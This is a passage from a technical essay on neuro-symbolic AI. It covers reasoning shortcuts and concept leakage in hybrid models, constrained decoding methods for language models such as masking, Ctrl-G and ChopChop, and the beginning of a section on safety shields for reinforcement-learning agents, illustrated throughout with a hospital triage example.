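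### How the network produced its symbols

In all the designs that keep a readable step, the explanation covers only what happens after the network produces its symbols. DeepProbLog can show that it answered 3 because it read a 1 and a 2, but not why it misread a 7 as the 1. To explain that step, Marra and colleagues suggest other methods, such as searching for circuits.

How much this leaves out depends on where the symbols sit. In the digit task, the network only has to recognise shapes, and the program does all the arithmetic. Steerling is nearly the reverse. Its concept layer holds 4% of its parameters, and only a weighted sum comes after it. The model works out that a patient's odd description suggests heart disease in earlier layers, which are as hard to read as those of any other language model. It is therefore a stretch to say Steerling *reasons* through its concepts, at least within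 a single step. Suppressing a concept changes the next word, and through that word the later steps, but not the computation that activated the concept. Madsen and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they state that their kind of interpretability doesn't make the whole model understandable.

The hospital would notice the gap as soon as it tried to stop a mistake from recurring. A nurse's correction helps the current patient, but engineers still have to find out what in the message caused the error. Masking words one at a time might provide a clue.

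## Do a network's symbols mean what their names say?

A nurse who changes "urgency" from 0.2 to 0.9 assumes that the number measures urgency, but the network and the rules would work the same way if the number had another name. McDermott warned programmers about this kind of mistake in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, he objects to researchers who call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" and mislead people, most of all themselves. He suggests that they call it "G0034" and see whether they can still convince anyone that it understands something.

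### Labels in a causal diagram

In 2022, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth extended the warning to logic and probability in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a well-known causal diagram in which the season affects how often it rains and how often the sprinkler runs, both of these wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The calculations use only the arrows and the probabilities, so the names that make the diagram look easy to read could be replaced with random strings without changing the results. The same diagram could also describe how the season affects a person's exercise and bedroom temperature, how both of these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

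Wentworth thinks interpretability means finding out what a variable corresponds to in the world. He argues that a node labelled "tree" needs this check as much as an unlabelled neuron does, so a causal model is no more interpretable than a neural network. He adds that without a label, people at least don't assume they already know what a neuron represents.

Several commenters agreed with the argument but thought the title went too far. A method that needs 5 unlabelled numbers to solve a problem can reasonably be called more interpretable than a neural network that needs 5,000, but neither is interpretable if the counts are a trillion and a quadrillion. Another commenter said the real difficulty is learning, since a network would also be readable if engineers chose the meaning of every neuron in advance and set the weights to match. On this view, the names in hand-built programs are wrong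 less often because the person who chose the name also wrote the computation behind it. Another pointed out that the game engine Unity and Pixar's renderer RenderMan are enormous symbolic models that remain readable, even though no one person understands all of either.

But people wrote Unity and RenderMan. In the hospital's hand-written priority policy, `pain(P)` refers to pain because the patient typed a number into a box marked "pain". In a hybrid, a network supplies that number, and it may have been trained without ever comparing the number with anyone's pain. Wentworth's objection is strongest where a learned component passes symbols to a hand-written one.

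Wentworth made a similar point in reply to Krueger, who had suggested building AI from understood parts. Wentworth liked the idea of readable logic on top of a neural network, but said that training a network to output certain symbols doesn't give them the intended meaning. Researchers would first need to use interpretability to find the right structures inside the network, then connect the logic to those. Krueger answered that engineers might get justified confidence in other ways, such as through experiments or a theory of how training gives symbols their meaning. Part of such a theory now exists, and it starts by describing one way training can go wrong.

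### Right answers from wrong concepts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies "reasoning shortcuts". A system has learned one if it gives the right answers and obeys its rules but assigns the wrong meaning to its symbols.

The smallest example has two yes-or-no concepts, a and b, and a rule that the label is a XOR b, which is 1 when the two differ. A network looks at an image and reports the concepts, and the rule computes the label. During training, the system receives only the correct label. Suppose the network learns to report the opposite of both concepts:

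| True a and b | Reported a and b | Label from the rule | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every label is correct, so the loss is zero and training has no error to correct. More examples wouldn't help, because the table already covers every case. The rule is also correct, and the system applies it perfectly.

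The error becomes visible when a person tries to correct the system. In the third row, a user might notice that a should be 1 and change it. Both concepts are then 1, so the label changes from 1, which was right, to 0, which is wrong. The correction was accurate, but the label would have stayed right only if the user had also corrected b.

### Pedestrians reported as red lights

Marconato's group gives a more worrying example, in which a car follows the first of these rules and an ambulance the second:

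```
car:        stop  if  red_light or pedestrian
ambulance:  stop  if  pedestrian or (red_light and not emergency)
```

The car's rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If the network labels every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should, and its makers see no errors. But if they reuse the network in an ambulance, which may drive through red lights in an emergency, the same mistake becomes dangerous. When a pedestrian steps onto the road, the network outputs "red light" and not "pedestrian", so the ambulance doesn't stop.

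The car's explanations were wrong from the start, since they would have attributed a stop to a red light that wasn't there. A formal proof that the car stops whenever `pedestrian` is true could also be misleading, because it doesn't protect pedestrians if the network never sets that symbol to true when they are present.

The hospital's priority policy has the same form as the car's rule, because either suspected cancer or severe pain makes a patient urgent. A network could label severe pain as suspected cancer and still give every patient the right slot. The mistake would appear only if the hospital added a rule that sends patients with suspected cancer to oncology.

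A network can also satisfy a rule trivially, without mixing up two concepts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate problem. Marra and colleagues give an example with three images of digits, where the only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule by labeling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

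Shortcuts matter to people who want to read the symbols, correct them or use them with new rules, which are the main reasons for having a readable layer. Someone who needs only correct decisions under the original rules may not care about them.

### How many shortcuts does a task allow?

Engineers can estimate the risk before they train anything. For each combination of true concepts, they consider every combination that the network might report instead. They keep the translations for which the rule still gives the right label on every training example. One of these is the correct translation, so

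number of shortcuts = translations that always give the right label − 1

In the XOR task, the combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give a label of 0. The network can output either combination for each of these inputs, giving 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. The other two combinations also allow four, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 translations, 15 of which are shortcuts.

In general, M combinations that share a label contribute a factor of Mᴹ. For the car, three of the four combinations of red light and pedestrian mean "stop", which gives 3³ × 1 = 27 translations. If the rule also requires a green light before the car may go, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", giving 7⁷ = 823,543. These counts assume that every combination occurs in training, and include only networks that always give the same output for the same combination.

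*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains when the count falls to zero. The simplest case is a rule that gives every combination its own label. If the label were 2a + b instead of a XOR b, the four combinations would give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the label would reveal both concepts.

The number of shortcuts also depends on the network's design. The 15 XOR shortcuts assume that the network processes both bits together. If it processes each bit separately, only the inversion remains. For the addition of two digits, a network that processes each image separately has no shortcuts, provided the training data include enough pairs. This is because two images of the same digit d must add up to 2d, and no other digit gives that sum when doubled.

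Shortcuts return when there are too few pairs. Suppose the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading of all four digits.

If the count is zero, then in systems such as DeepProbLog, any model that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the intended concepts, as long as the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. Engineers can know this without looking inside the network, which is the kind of confidence Krueger had in mind. However, real models don't fit perfectly, and small label errors can allow larger concept errors. For two separately read inputs, Wang and colleagues' bound on the concept error grows with the square root of the label error. Ignoring a constant factor, a label error of 1% guarantees only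 that the concept error is below about 10%.

Real tasks have too many translations to list. A program called countrss estimates how many there are by writing the problem as a logical formula and approximately counting the formula's solutions. To keep the formula manageable, it assumes the network handles each concept separately. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead examines whether the rules leave exactly one possible meaning for the symbols.

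All these methods take the rule as given. A system that also learns the rule has more ways to go wrong. In the XOR task, it could invert a alone, learn the opposite rule, and still get every label right.

### Concept accuracy beside label accuracy

A high count shows that shortcuts are possible, but training might still find the intended concepts. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 with DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic. They first used data containing every combination of concepts, and trained each system repeatedly until they had 30 nearly perfect models.

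On the parity of three bits, every model had learned a shortcut. On the addition of two digits, between 83% and 100% of the models had, depending on the system. When the researchers forced the models to handle each concept separately, the share fell to zero on both tasks. (Unlike with two bits, inverting all three bits changes the parity, so one network that reads each bit in turn can't get away with it.)

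Reading the digits separately was not enough when the training data were incomplete. In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, training used 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then swap even and odd digits, for example by reading 4 and 8 as 5 and 7, which also add up to 12. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 100.

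| Task and system | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving scenes, DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving scenes, DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The semantic loss model predicted almost all the labels correctly but misread nearly every digit. The pairs were chosen to make shortcuts possible, so these results don't measure how common the problem is elsewhere. The driving task, BDD-OIA, is closer to ordinary use. It uses real scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions, and DeepProbLog again predicted the actions much better than the concepts.

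The concept score of 39.4 probably overstates the effect of shortcuts. A model trained directly on concept labels reached only about 60, so training without them accounts for roughly 20 points of the shortfall. Much of the rest may come from difficult images and bad annotations. In many scenes that called for a left turn, the annotators had marked the necessary concepts as absent.

Systems other than these three can have the same problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that shortcuts can affect any hybrid whose training objective doesn't measure the quality of the concepts. Nobody knows how often shortcuts occur in deployed systems, because finding out usually requires the concept labels that developers wanted to avoid collecting.

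### Concept labels

The most direct remedy is for people to label the concepts in the training data. If the labels cover every possible combination of concepts, only the correct translation fits them. But k yes-or-no concepts have 2ᵏ combinations, so labeling them all quickly becomes impractical, and partial labels guarantee much less.

In the driving task, concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the label score by about three. On MNIST-EvenOdd, concept labels alone left DeepProbLog's concept score at 0.1. The score rose to 88.0 when the researchers also rewarded the network for using all the digits about equally often, and to 96.2 when they also required it to reconstruct the images. With the same three measures, the semantic loss method reached a concept score of only 47.2. Reconstruction prevents a network from merging two digits into one, but not from swapping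 them.

A newer method needs far fewer labels. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), the network compares each input with a labelled example of each concept, called a prototype, and picks the concept whose prototype is most similar. The method was tested on rsbench, a set of tasks designed to expose shortcuts. With very few labels, it significantly improved the concepts the network learned on MNIST-EvenOdd, the logic task Kand-Logic and the driving scenes. According to the 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues, one labelled example per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every concept would, provided that the inputs for each concept form a separate cluster.

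Digits are more likely to form such clusters than patients' descriptions of chest pain. Even with prototypes, some shortcuts remained in the driving task.

Developers can also use a large pretrained model to supply the labels, as Guide Labs did with a labelling model for Steerling. Marra and colleagues note that a bottleneck built this way may inherit the pretrained model's mistakes about what a concept means. Someone then has to check whether that model applies a label such as "urgent" correctly.

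### Concept leakage

A network can learn a concept correctly and still use it to pass on other information, which researchers call concept leakage. This can happen because a bottleneck usually outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, and the exact value can encode extra information.

Suppose the hospital's bottleneck has a labelled concept "urgent" but none for patients who have missed earlier appointments. If missed appointments help to predict the slot, the network might output 0.99 for urgent patients who have always turned up and 0.97 for urgent patients who haven't. Both values round to "urgent", so the concept is 100% accurate. The usual training penalty for a true concept is −ln(output), which is 0.010 for the first group and 0.030 for the second. The code therefore costs only 0.02 per patient. A learned final step can recover the hidden fact by computing

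100 × (urgent − 0.98)

which gives +1 for the first group and −1 for the second. A nurse sees two urgent patients and has no idea why one of them waits longer. If she sets the second patient's value to 1.00, she erases the code, and the slot may change even though the patient was already marked urgent.

Leakage could explain why correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse in one of Koh's jointly trained x-ray models. The corrections may have removed information that the final step was using. Koh's independent training makes leakage less likely, because the final step is not trained on the network's decimals. But the independent model was less accurate on the birds than the joint one, and leakage may account for part of the difference.

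Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would remove the code in the decimals. The system would lose whatever accuracy the code added, unless engineers made "missed earlier appointments" a separate concept. Adding that concept would at least let the hospital decide whether patients who had missed appointments should wait longer.

### Several tasks

Adding a second task can rule out shortcuts without any concept labels. Marconato and colleagues trained three systems on three pairs of digits. The concept score was 0.0 for every system when they predicted only the sum, and between 38 and 78 when they predicted only the product. It rose to at least 98 when they predicted both.

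The second task has to separate the concepts that the first one confuses. For the images that show 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, adding the products 20 and 6 isn't quite enough to leave only the intended reading, contrary to Marconato and colleagues' 2025 overview. A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 also gets every sum and product right. Adding a third pair, such as 5 and 3, would rule out the swap.

For the hospital, choosing between the oncology and pain clinics might work as a second task, because it separates suspected cancer from severe pain. Someone would still have to collect the correct clinic for each patient, and a suitable second task isn't always available. The hospital could also add a rule. For the driving example, the 2025 overview suggests a rule that red and green lights can't be on together, which helps to distinguish red lights from pedestrians. This doesn't work for addition,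 because changing the rule would change the task.

### Uncertainty and the independence assumption

When the labels don't determine what a symbol means, a system could at least be uncertain about it. Suppose the network can tell that a scene requires the car to stop, but its training gives it no way to know whether to call the cause a red light or a pedestrian. It should give each possibility a probability of 0.5. Many hybrids can't represent this, because they predict each concept separately and multiply the probabilities:

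| Red light | Pedestrian | Intended probability | Probability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0.25 |
| yes | no | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| no | yes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| yes | yes | 0 | 0.25 |

The independent version gives a 25% chance that the road is clear, so the probability of stopping is only 0.75 and the loss is −ln 0.75 = 0.29. The network can reduce the loss to zero by assigning "red light" a probability of 1, even though nothing in the data favours that name. Training therefore pushes it towards unjustified confidence.

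Marra and colleagues stress that assuming independence is a modelling choice, which hybrids don't require. DeepProbLog programs, for example, can connect concepts through a shared cause. But a model of all the combinations can be very large. For the 21 driving concepts, separate predictions need 21 numbers, while a full table of joint probabilities needs 2²¹ − 1, or about 2.1 million. More compact models exist, though they add complexity and often rely on approximations. Dropping the assumption allows the system to represent uncertainty about which name is correct, but doesn't resolve it.

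An ensemble of ordinary networks can represent the same uncertainty. Engineers train several models to high label accuracy and average their concept predictions. If one model predicts a red light and another a pedestrian, their average matches the intended column in the table, and both still predict that the car should stop. A method called BEARS uses this idea to flag concepts that a shortcut may have affected. Training several models takes more compute than training one, and agreement between them proves little, because they may all have learned the same shortcut. Disagreement is more informative, so the hospital could ask nurses to label only the concepts on which its models disagree, instead of every concept in every message.

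## Can an algorithm constrain what a language model writes?

A rule about "urgency" can fail because a neural network assigns that symbol the wrong value. Rules about the form of a text avoid this problem because their symbols are the words and characters themselves, which an algorithm can read directly.

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one.

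Constrained decoding adds a step before each token is chosen. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a version in which a parser takes the text so far and a formal grammar and returns the tokens that may come next. The software then sets the probability of every other token to zero (called masking) and scales up the remaining probabilities so they add to 1.

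For simpler rules, a finite automaton can replace the parser. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, give the example of a text that must contain the phrase "gets cold":

```
start    reads "gets"    →  halfway     reads anything else  →  start
halfway  reads "cold"    →  done        reads "gets"         →  halfway

reads anything else  →  start
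done     reads anything  →  done
```

The text is valid if the automaton is in the "done" state at the end.

Masking adds little time. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured a slowdown of 8% on Llama 3.1 8B. But masking needs the model's probabilities, so the hospital couldn't add its own grammar to a model whose supplier hides them. It would have to use whatever constrained decoding the supplier offers, such as the version in OpenAI's programming interface.

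Standard masking also doesn't guarantee valid text. Dang's group points out that the usual systems remove a token only if no valid ending of any length could follow it. In JSON, a common data format that encloses records in braces, a model can therefore keep opening braces until it reaches its length limit, without closing them. In a test on function calls (requests to other software) of up to 128 tokens, about 5% of the masked outputs broke the required JSON format. The group fixed this by also removing tokens after which no valid ending would fit within the limit, which raised the slowdown to only 10%.

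### How masking distorts the model's choices

Suppose a text can start with token A or token B. The model gives A a probability of 0.9, but only 1% of the texts that start with A are valid when complete, compared with 90% of those that start with B.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Share of valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% |
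| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 91% |

If we let the model write freely and discarded the invalid texts, 91% of the remaining texts would start with B. With masking, 90% of texts start with A, because masking removes neither token when both can lead to a valid ending. Masking must then force the texts that start with A into an ending that the model would have written one time in a hundred, which can make the prose clumsy.

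*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a more extreme case. The valid texts are strings of five binary digits, and a string that starts with 0 may only continue with 0s. That leaves 17 valid strings, 16 of which start with 1. A model that gives every string the same probability should write 00000 once in 17 valid attempts, but with masking it does so half the time.

The distortion disappears if every permitted token has the same chance of leading to a valid ending. A model that nearly always gets the format right without masking is close to that case, so masking barely changes what it writes.

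Throwing away invalid texts gives the right proportions but can take too long. In the example with A and B, 9.9% of unconstrained texts are valid, so the software needs about ten attempts for each text it keeps. If one text in a million were valid, it would need about a million attempts.

### Ctrl-G

There is an exact correction that doesn't throw anything away. For each possible next token, the software computes

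new probability ∝ model's probability × chance that the finished text will satisfy the rule

and then scales the results to add up to 1. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves, using Bayes' rule, that this reproduces the model's own distribution over valid texts. The hard part is the second factor, which is a sum over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ continuations of ten tokens.

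Zhang and colleagues' system, Ctrl-G, estimates that factor with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text. At each step it moves from one hidden state to another with a fixed probability, then produces a token with a probability that depends only on the new state. The system works in three steps:

1. Engineers sample texts from the language model and train the hidden Markov model to imitate them. For Tulu 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, they used 5 million samples and 32,768 hidden states.
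2. Someone writes the rule as a finite automaton.
3. Before each token, the program looks up the chance of success for every candidate, multiplies, and picks.

The program can compute those chances because the simple model's future depends only on its current state. Let z be the hidden state, s the automaton's state and k the number of tokens left:

chance(z, s, k) = Σ P(z′ | z) · P(v | z′) · chance(z′, s′, k − 1)      over all next states z′ and tokens v

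Here s′ is the automaton's state after it reads v. With no tokens left, the chance is 1 if the text is valid and 0 if it isn't, so the program starts there and works backwards.

Take a hidden Markov model with only one state, which always produces "gets" with probability 0.2, "cold" with 0.3 and something else with 0.5. The text must contain "gets cold", the automaton is in its start state, and three tokens remain. If the next token is "gets", the last two can succeed as "cold" plus anything (0.3) or as "gets cold" (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), for a total of 0.36. If the next token is anything else, only "gets cold" will do, and the chance is 0.06. Suppose the language model gave "gets" a probability of 0.1:

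```
gets             0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036   →  40%
anything else    0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054   →  60%
```

The rule raises the probability of "gets" from 10% to 40%, while masking would leave it at 10% and force the phrase into the last two places if it hadn't appeared earlier. A poor estimate can make the text awkward but not invalid, because any token that makes success impossible still has its probability multiplied by zero.

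Zhang and colleagues show the difference with a sentence that has to end with "in the park". Software that only masks tokens produced fragments about a silhouette and something "heavily secured", followed by the required phrase. Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

They also tested it on 800 story passages. The models had to continue a story or fill a gap in it. In most cases, they also had to include up to three given phrases, keep to a given length, or both. Human raters scored the writing from 1 to 5 without knowing these requirements.

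| Task and measure | GPT-4 | Ctrl-G with Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing: rules met | 57% | 100% |
| Continuing: average quality | 4.40 | 4.08 |
| Continuing: rules met and quality above 3 | 56% | 92% |
| Filling a gap: rules met | 36% | 100% |
| Filling a gap: average quality | 3.44 | 3.67 |
| Filling a gap: rules met and quality above 3 | 24% | 79% |

GPT-4 received only written instructions, whereas the researchers had further trained Tulu 2 on 3,000 story examples. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Still, if software needs every output to meet the rules, a model that meets them about half the time is of little use, even if it writes better.

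### Later guides

Some rules need an enormous automaton. If the tenth token from the end must be a keyword, an ordinary automaton has to keep track of which of the last ten tokens were keywords, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. A nondeterministic automaton, which can follow several paths at once, needs only about ten states. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, built a guide called NFA-LM that works with these compact automata and estimates the chance of success by sampling. They tested it on 500 difficult rules about where and how often keywords appear, with the small models Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B. The table shows the results for Gemma, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna for comparison:

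| Method | Rules met, of 500 | Average time | Quality (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, instructions only | 306 | 1.9 s | 2.93 |
| Gemma, instructions only | 227 | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| Gemma with masking | 500 | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Gemma with Ctrl-G | 217 | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| Gemma with NFA-LM | 500 | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

Even a 2026 model therefore breaks many such rules when it is only instructed to follow them. Masking met every rule but greatly reduced the text's quality. In one case, the text had to use the same keyword before and after "and". The masked model finished its sentence, wrote "end" dozens of times, and added "and uses" near the length limit.

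When Ctrl-G failed, it had run out of time or memory. Its text scored higher than NFA-LM's, which Sun and Meel think is because Ctrl-G computes the chances exactly. Another possible reason is that the scores cover only successful outputs, and Ctrl-G succeeded mainly on the smaller rules, which may have been easier to write for. Sun and Meel also prove a bound on how far NFA-LM's estimate can be from the hidden Markov model's, but nobody has bounded how far that model is from the language model.

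On more practical tasks, the gains are small. Dang and colleagues combined a guide like Ctrl-G's with several drafts written in parallel, repeatedly dropping weak drafts and copying strong ones. With 16 drafts, 71.6% of function calls were correct, compared with 69.7% for ordinary masking. With eight drafts, 69.1% of database queries were correct using the guide, 67.2% using ordinary masking, and 69.0% using the low-compute mask that accounts for the length limit. The guide made generating each token three to ten times slower. For records like the hospital's, the low-compute mask looks like the better choice.

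Developers can also train the model to fit the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) rewards outputs that are likely given the input and from which the input can be reconstructed. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this beat ordinary masking by 9.8 points on average, with no extra computation when the model runs. A new grammar would presumably require more training, while a Ctrl-G user only has to write a new automaton.

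### Rules about what code means

A program can be grammatically correct even if it multiplies a customer's address by a number. Languages such as TypeScript have type rules against this, but the grammars that masking tools use can't express those rules.

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) enforces such rules while the model writes. In a small example, the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. Suppose it has written `1+2`. ChopChop represents all the programs that could start this way, removes those that break a rule, and checks whether any remain. Adding another `+` would make 2 one of the numbers, so no valid program would remain and ChopChop blocks it. Another digit is allowed, because the text could still become `1+221`. The check is possible because even an infinite set of programs often has a finite description, though no algorithm can decide every such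 question.

The researchers gave three models 72 TypeScript tasks at five settings of randomness, for 360 attempts each, and counted the programs that compiled:

| Method | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 214 | 308 | 259 |
| Grammar only | 126 | 289 | 236 |
| ChopChop | 274 | 339 | 319 |
| An earlier tool built only for TypeScript | 337 | 351 | 347 |

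Grammar alone did worse than no constraint. Nagy and colleagues think this is probably because their grammar covers only a small part of TypeScript, so it blocked programs that would have compiled. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that small models gain more than large ones from a constraint that fits the target language.

A program can compile and still compute the wrong thing, so a second, stricter test required a new program equivalent to a given one. ChopChop succeeded on 38 to 45 of 50 attempts per model when the models marked where their code began and ended, compared with 0 to 13 without constraints. But this kind of rule needs a correct program to start from, and programmers usually don't have one.

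One model constrained only by a grammar wrote "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program" instead of code. The grammar accepted the sentence because a row of words could count as a series of function calls. This is a small example of a problem Marra and colleagues warn about, where a system provably satisfies its specification but doesn't do what the user meant.

An algorithm can also block a bad token too late, after the model has already made its mistake. One model declared a value constant and later tried to change it. The mistake was the declaration, which ChopChop's type rules would allow, though they would forbid the change. The models often couldn't recover from such conflicts, and at best filled the space with comments or blank lines.

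The checks added between 64 and 204 milliseconds per token on the TypeScript tasks. Nagy and colleagues describe this kind of overhead as very small, but the checks more than doubled the running time of CodeLlama 13B, which normally takes 81 milliseconds per token.

### Do format rules harm reasoning?

Software often needs a model's answer in JSON, and many developers suspect that this makes the answer worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported a significant decline in reasoning under format restrictions, but the effect depended on the task. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode on the diagnosis data set DDXPlus. The paper suggests this may be because the format limited the answers the model could choose from.

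In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed those evaluations on behalf of .txt, a company that sells structured generation. An independent post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, accepted much of the rebuttal. For Llama 3 8B, it attributed most of the reported loss to poor prompts, unfair comparisons and a faulty way of extracting answers, but it still found that structured outputs can reduce performance.

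Tests from 2026 separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, and their results differ. *The Format Tax* (2026) finds that most open-weight models lose accuracy when the prompt asks for structured output, whether or not a decoder enforces it, while recent closed models no longer seem to. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also finds that the request itself can lower accuracy. Claude Haiku scored 80.7% with detailed prose instructions and 52.5% with equivalent JSON instructions, while the stronger Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% either way. On competition mathematics, even Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0%. The paper proposes that formatting competes with reasoning when a problem is close to the limit of what the model can do.

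*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite. On grade-school maths problems, asking three open models for JSON lowered accuracy only slightly or even raised it, but enforcing the grammar lowered it by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. The distortion described above might explain part of this, since a mask does more damage to a model whose usual answers rarely fit the grammar. Three models are too few to settle the question, and the researchers had switched off the models' separate thinking stage, which probably made the losses larger than they would be in normal use.

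Researchers agree more about the remedy, which is to let the model reason freely before it has to follow a format. *The Format Tax* recovered most of the lost accuracy with a thinking stage or a second pass that reformats the answer. *CRANE* (2025), which alternates between free reasoning and constrained output, did better than either alone on every model tested. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) turns the constraint on when the model writes a particular trigger token. The hospital's assistant could work out the right clinic in ordinary prose and follow the grammar only when it writes the booking record.

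A constraint can also improve reasoning slightly. Tulu 2 failed to use all the numbers in the question on 293 of 1,319 grade-school maths problems. When Zhang and colleagues used Ctrl-G to promote the use of those numbers, accuracy on these problems rose by 3.4 percentage points, to 28.3%.

### Requirements without a formal definition

These methods all need a rule that a program can check. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, point out that style, safety and persona have no simple logical definition. Their system keeps Ctrl-G's hidden Markov model but replaces the automaton with a classifier. The classifier gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights to score the whole text. For GPT-2 Large, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 25.4% to 1.6%. The system took about 10% more time per token,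 and training a classifier for a new attribute took only seconds.

That is a large improvement but not a guarantee, and the score depends on a crude idea of meaning. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, "the doctor hurt the patient" and "the patient hurt the doctor" get the same score. Weng and colleagues accept that toxicity doesn't really break down into separate words, but they chose this simple classifier because it allows an exact sum over all the continuations the hidden Markov model can produce.

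Honesty is harder still, because it depends on more than the text. If the assistant writes "your scan is clear", the sentence may be honest for one patient and a lie for another, but an automaton that reads only the sentence must treat both cases alike. Giving the checker the scan report would let it catch a false statement. To determine whether that statement was a lie or an honest mistake, the hospital would also need to know what information the model had and how it used it.

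Constrained decoding reveals very little about why a language model assigns the probabilities it does. A log from the "gets cold" example could show that the rule raised the probability of "gets" from 10% to 40%, but not why the model gave it 10%.

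## Can an algorithm block unsafe actions, and what does its guarantee cover?

The hospital's assistant can do more damage with an action than with a sentence, for example by cancelling an operation. An algorithm can check the form of a sentence from its text alone, but whether an action is safe depends on what happens next, so the algorithm also needs a description of the assistant's environment.

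### Penalties and proofs about networks

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that earn more. The simplest way to discourage accidents is to subtract points for them. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 extra points for taking a short cut with a 5% chance of an accident, and loses 100 points if an accident happens. The average loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 points, which is less than the 10 points gained, so the robot learns to take the short cut.

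A penalty of 1,000 points would raise the average loss to 50, and the robot should learn to take the longer route. But it learns how likely an accident is by having accidents. Like any training penalty, this one guarantees nothing in a building the robot hasn't seen before.

Engineers could instead try to prove that the trained network never chooses the short cut. Solvers can do this for some small networks. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difficulty grows exponentially with a network's depth and width, so solvers can't handle modern language models unless someone greatly simplifies the models first. A shield avoids this problem because it checks the network's actions without analyzing how the network chose them.

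### Computing a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield for an agent that is still learning. Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five cells, with a hazard in cell 5. It can stay, move left, or move right. Moving right takes it one or two cells, depending on how well its wheels grip.

1. Someone writes the safety rule, which here is that the robot must never enter cell 5. Alshiekh and colleagues use temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. It can therefore express rules about sequences too, such as "a valve that opens must stay open for at least three seconds".
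2. Someone models the environment. The model can be coarse, because it only has to list what each action might lead to. It needs no probabilities and can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule.
3. A program treats the situation as a game against the environment, which always picks the worst outcome that the model permits. The program finds the states from which the robot can stay safe forever.
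4. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are among those states.

For the corridor, steps 3 and 4 look like this:

```
safe = {1, 2, 3, 4}
repeat
    remove every cell where each action could lead outside safe
until nothing changes
allow an action only if all its outcomes are in safe
```

The robot can always stay where it is, so the program removes no cells. The shield then treats "right" as follows:

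| Robot's cell | "Right" can lead to | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | allows it |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | allows it |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | forbids it |
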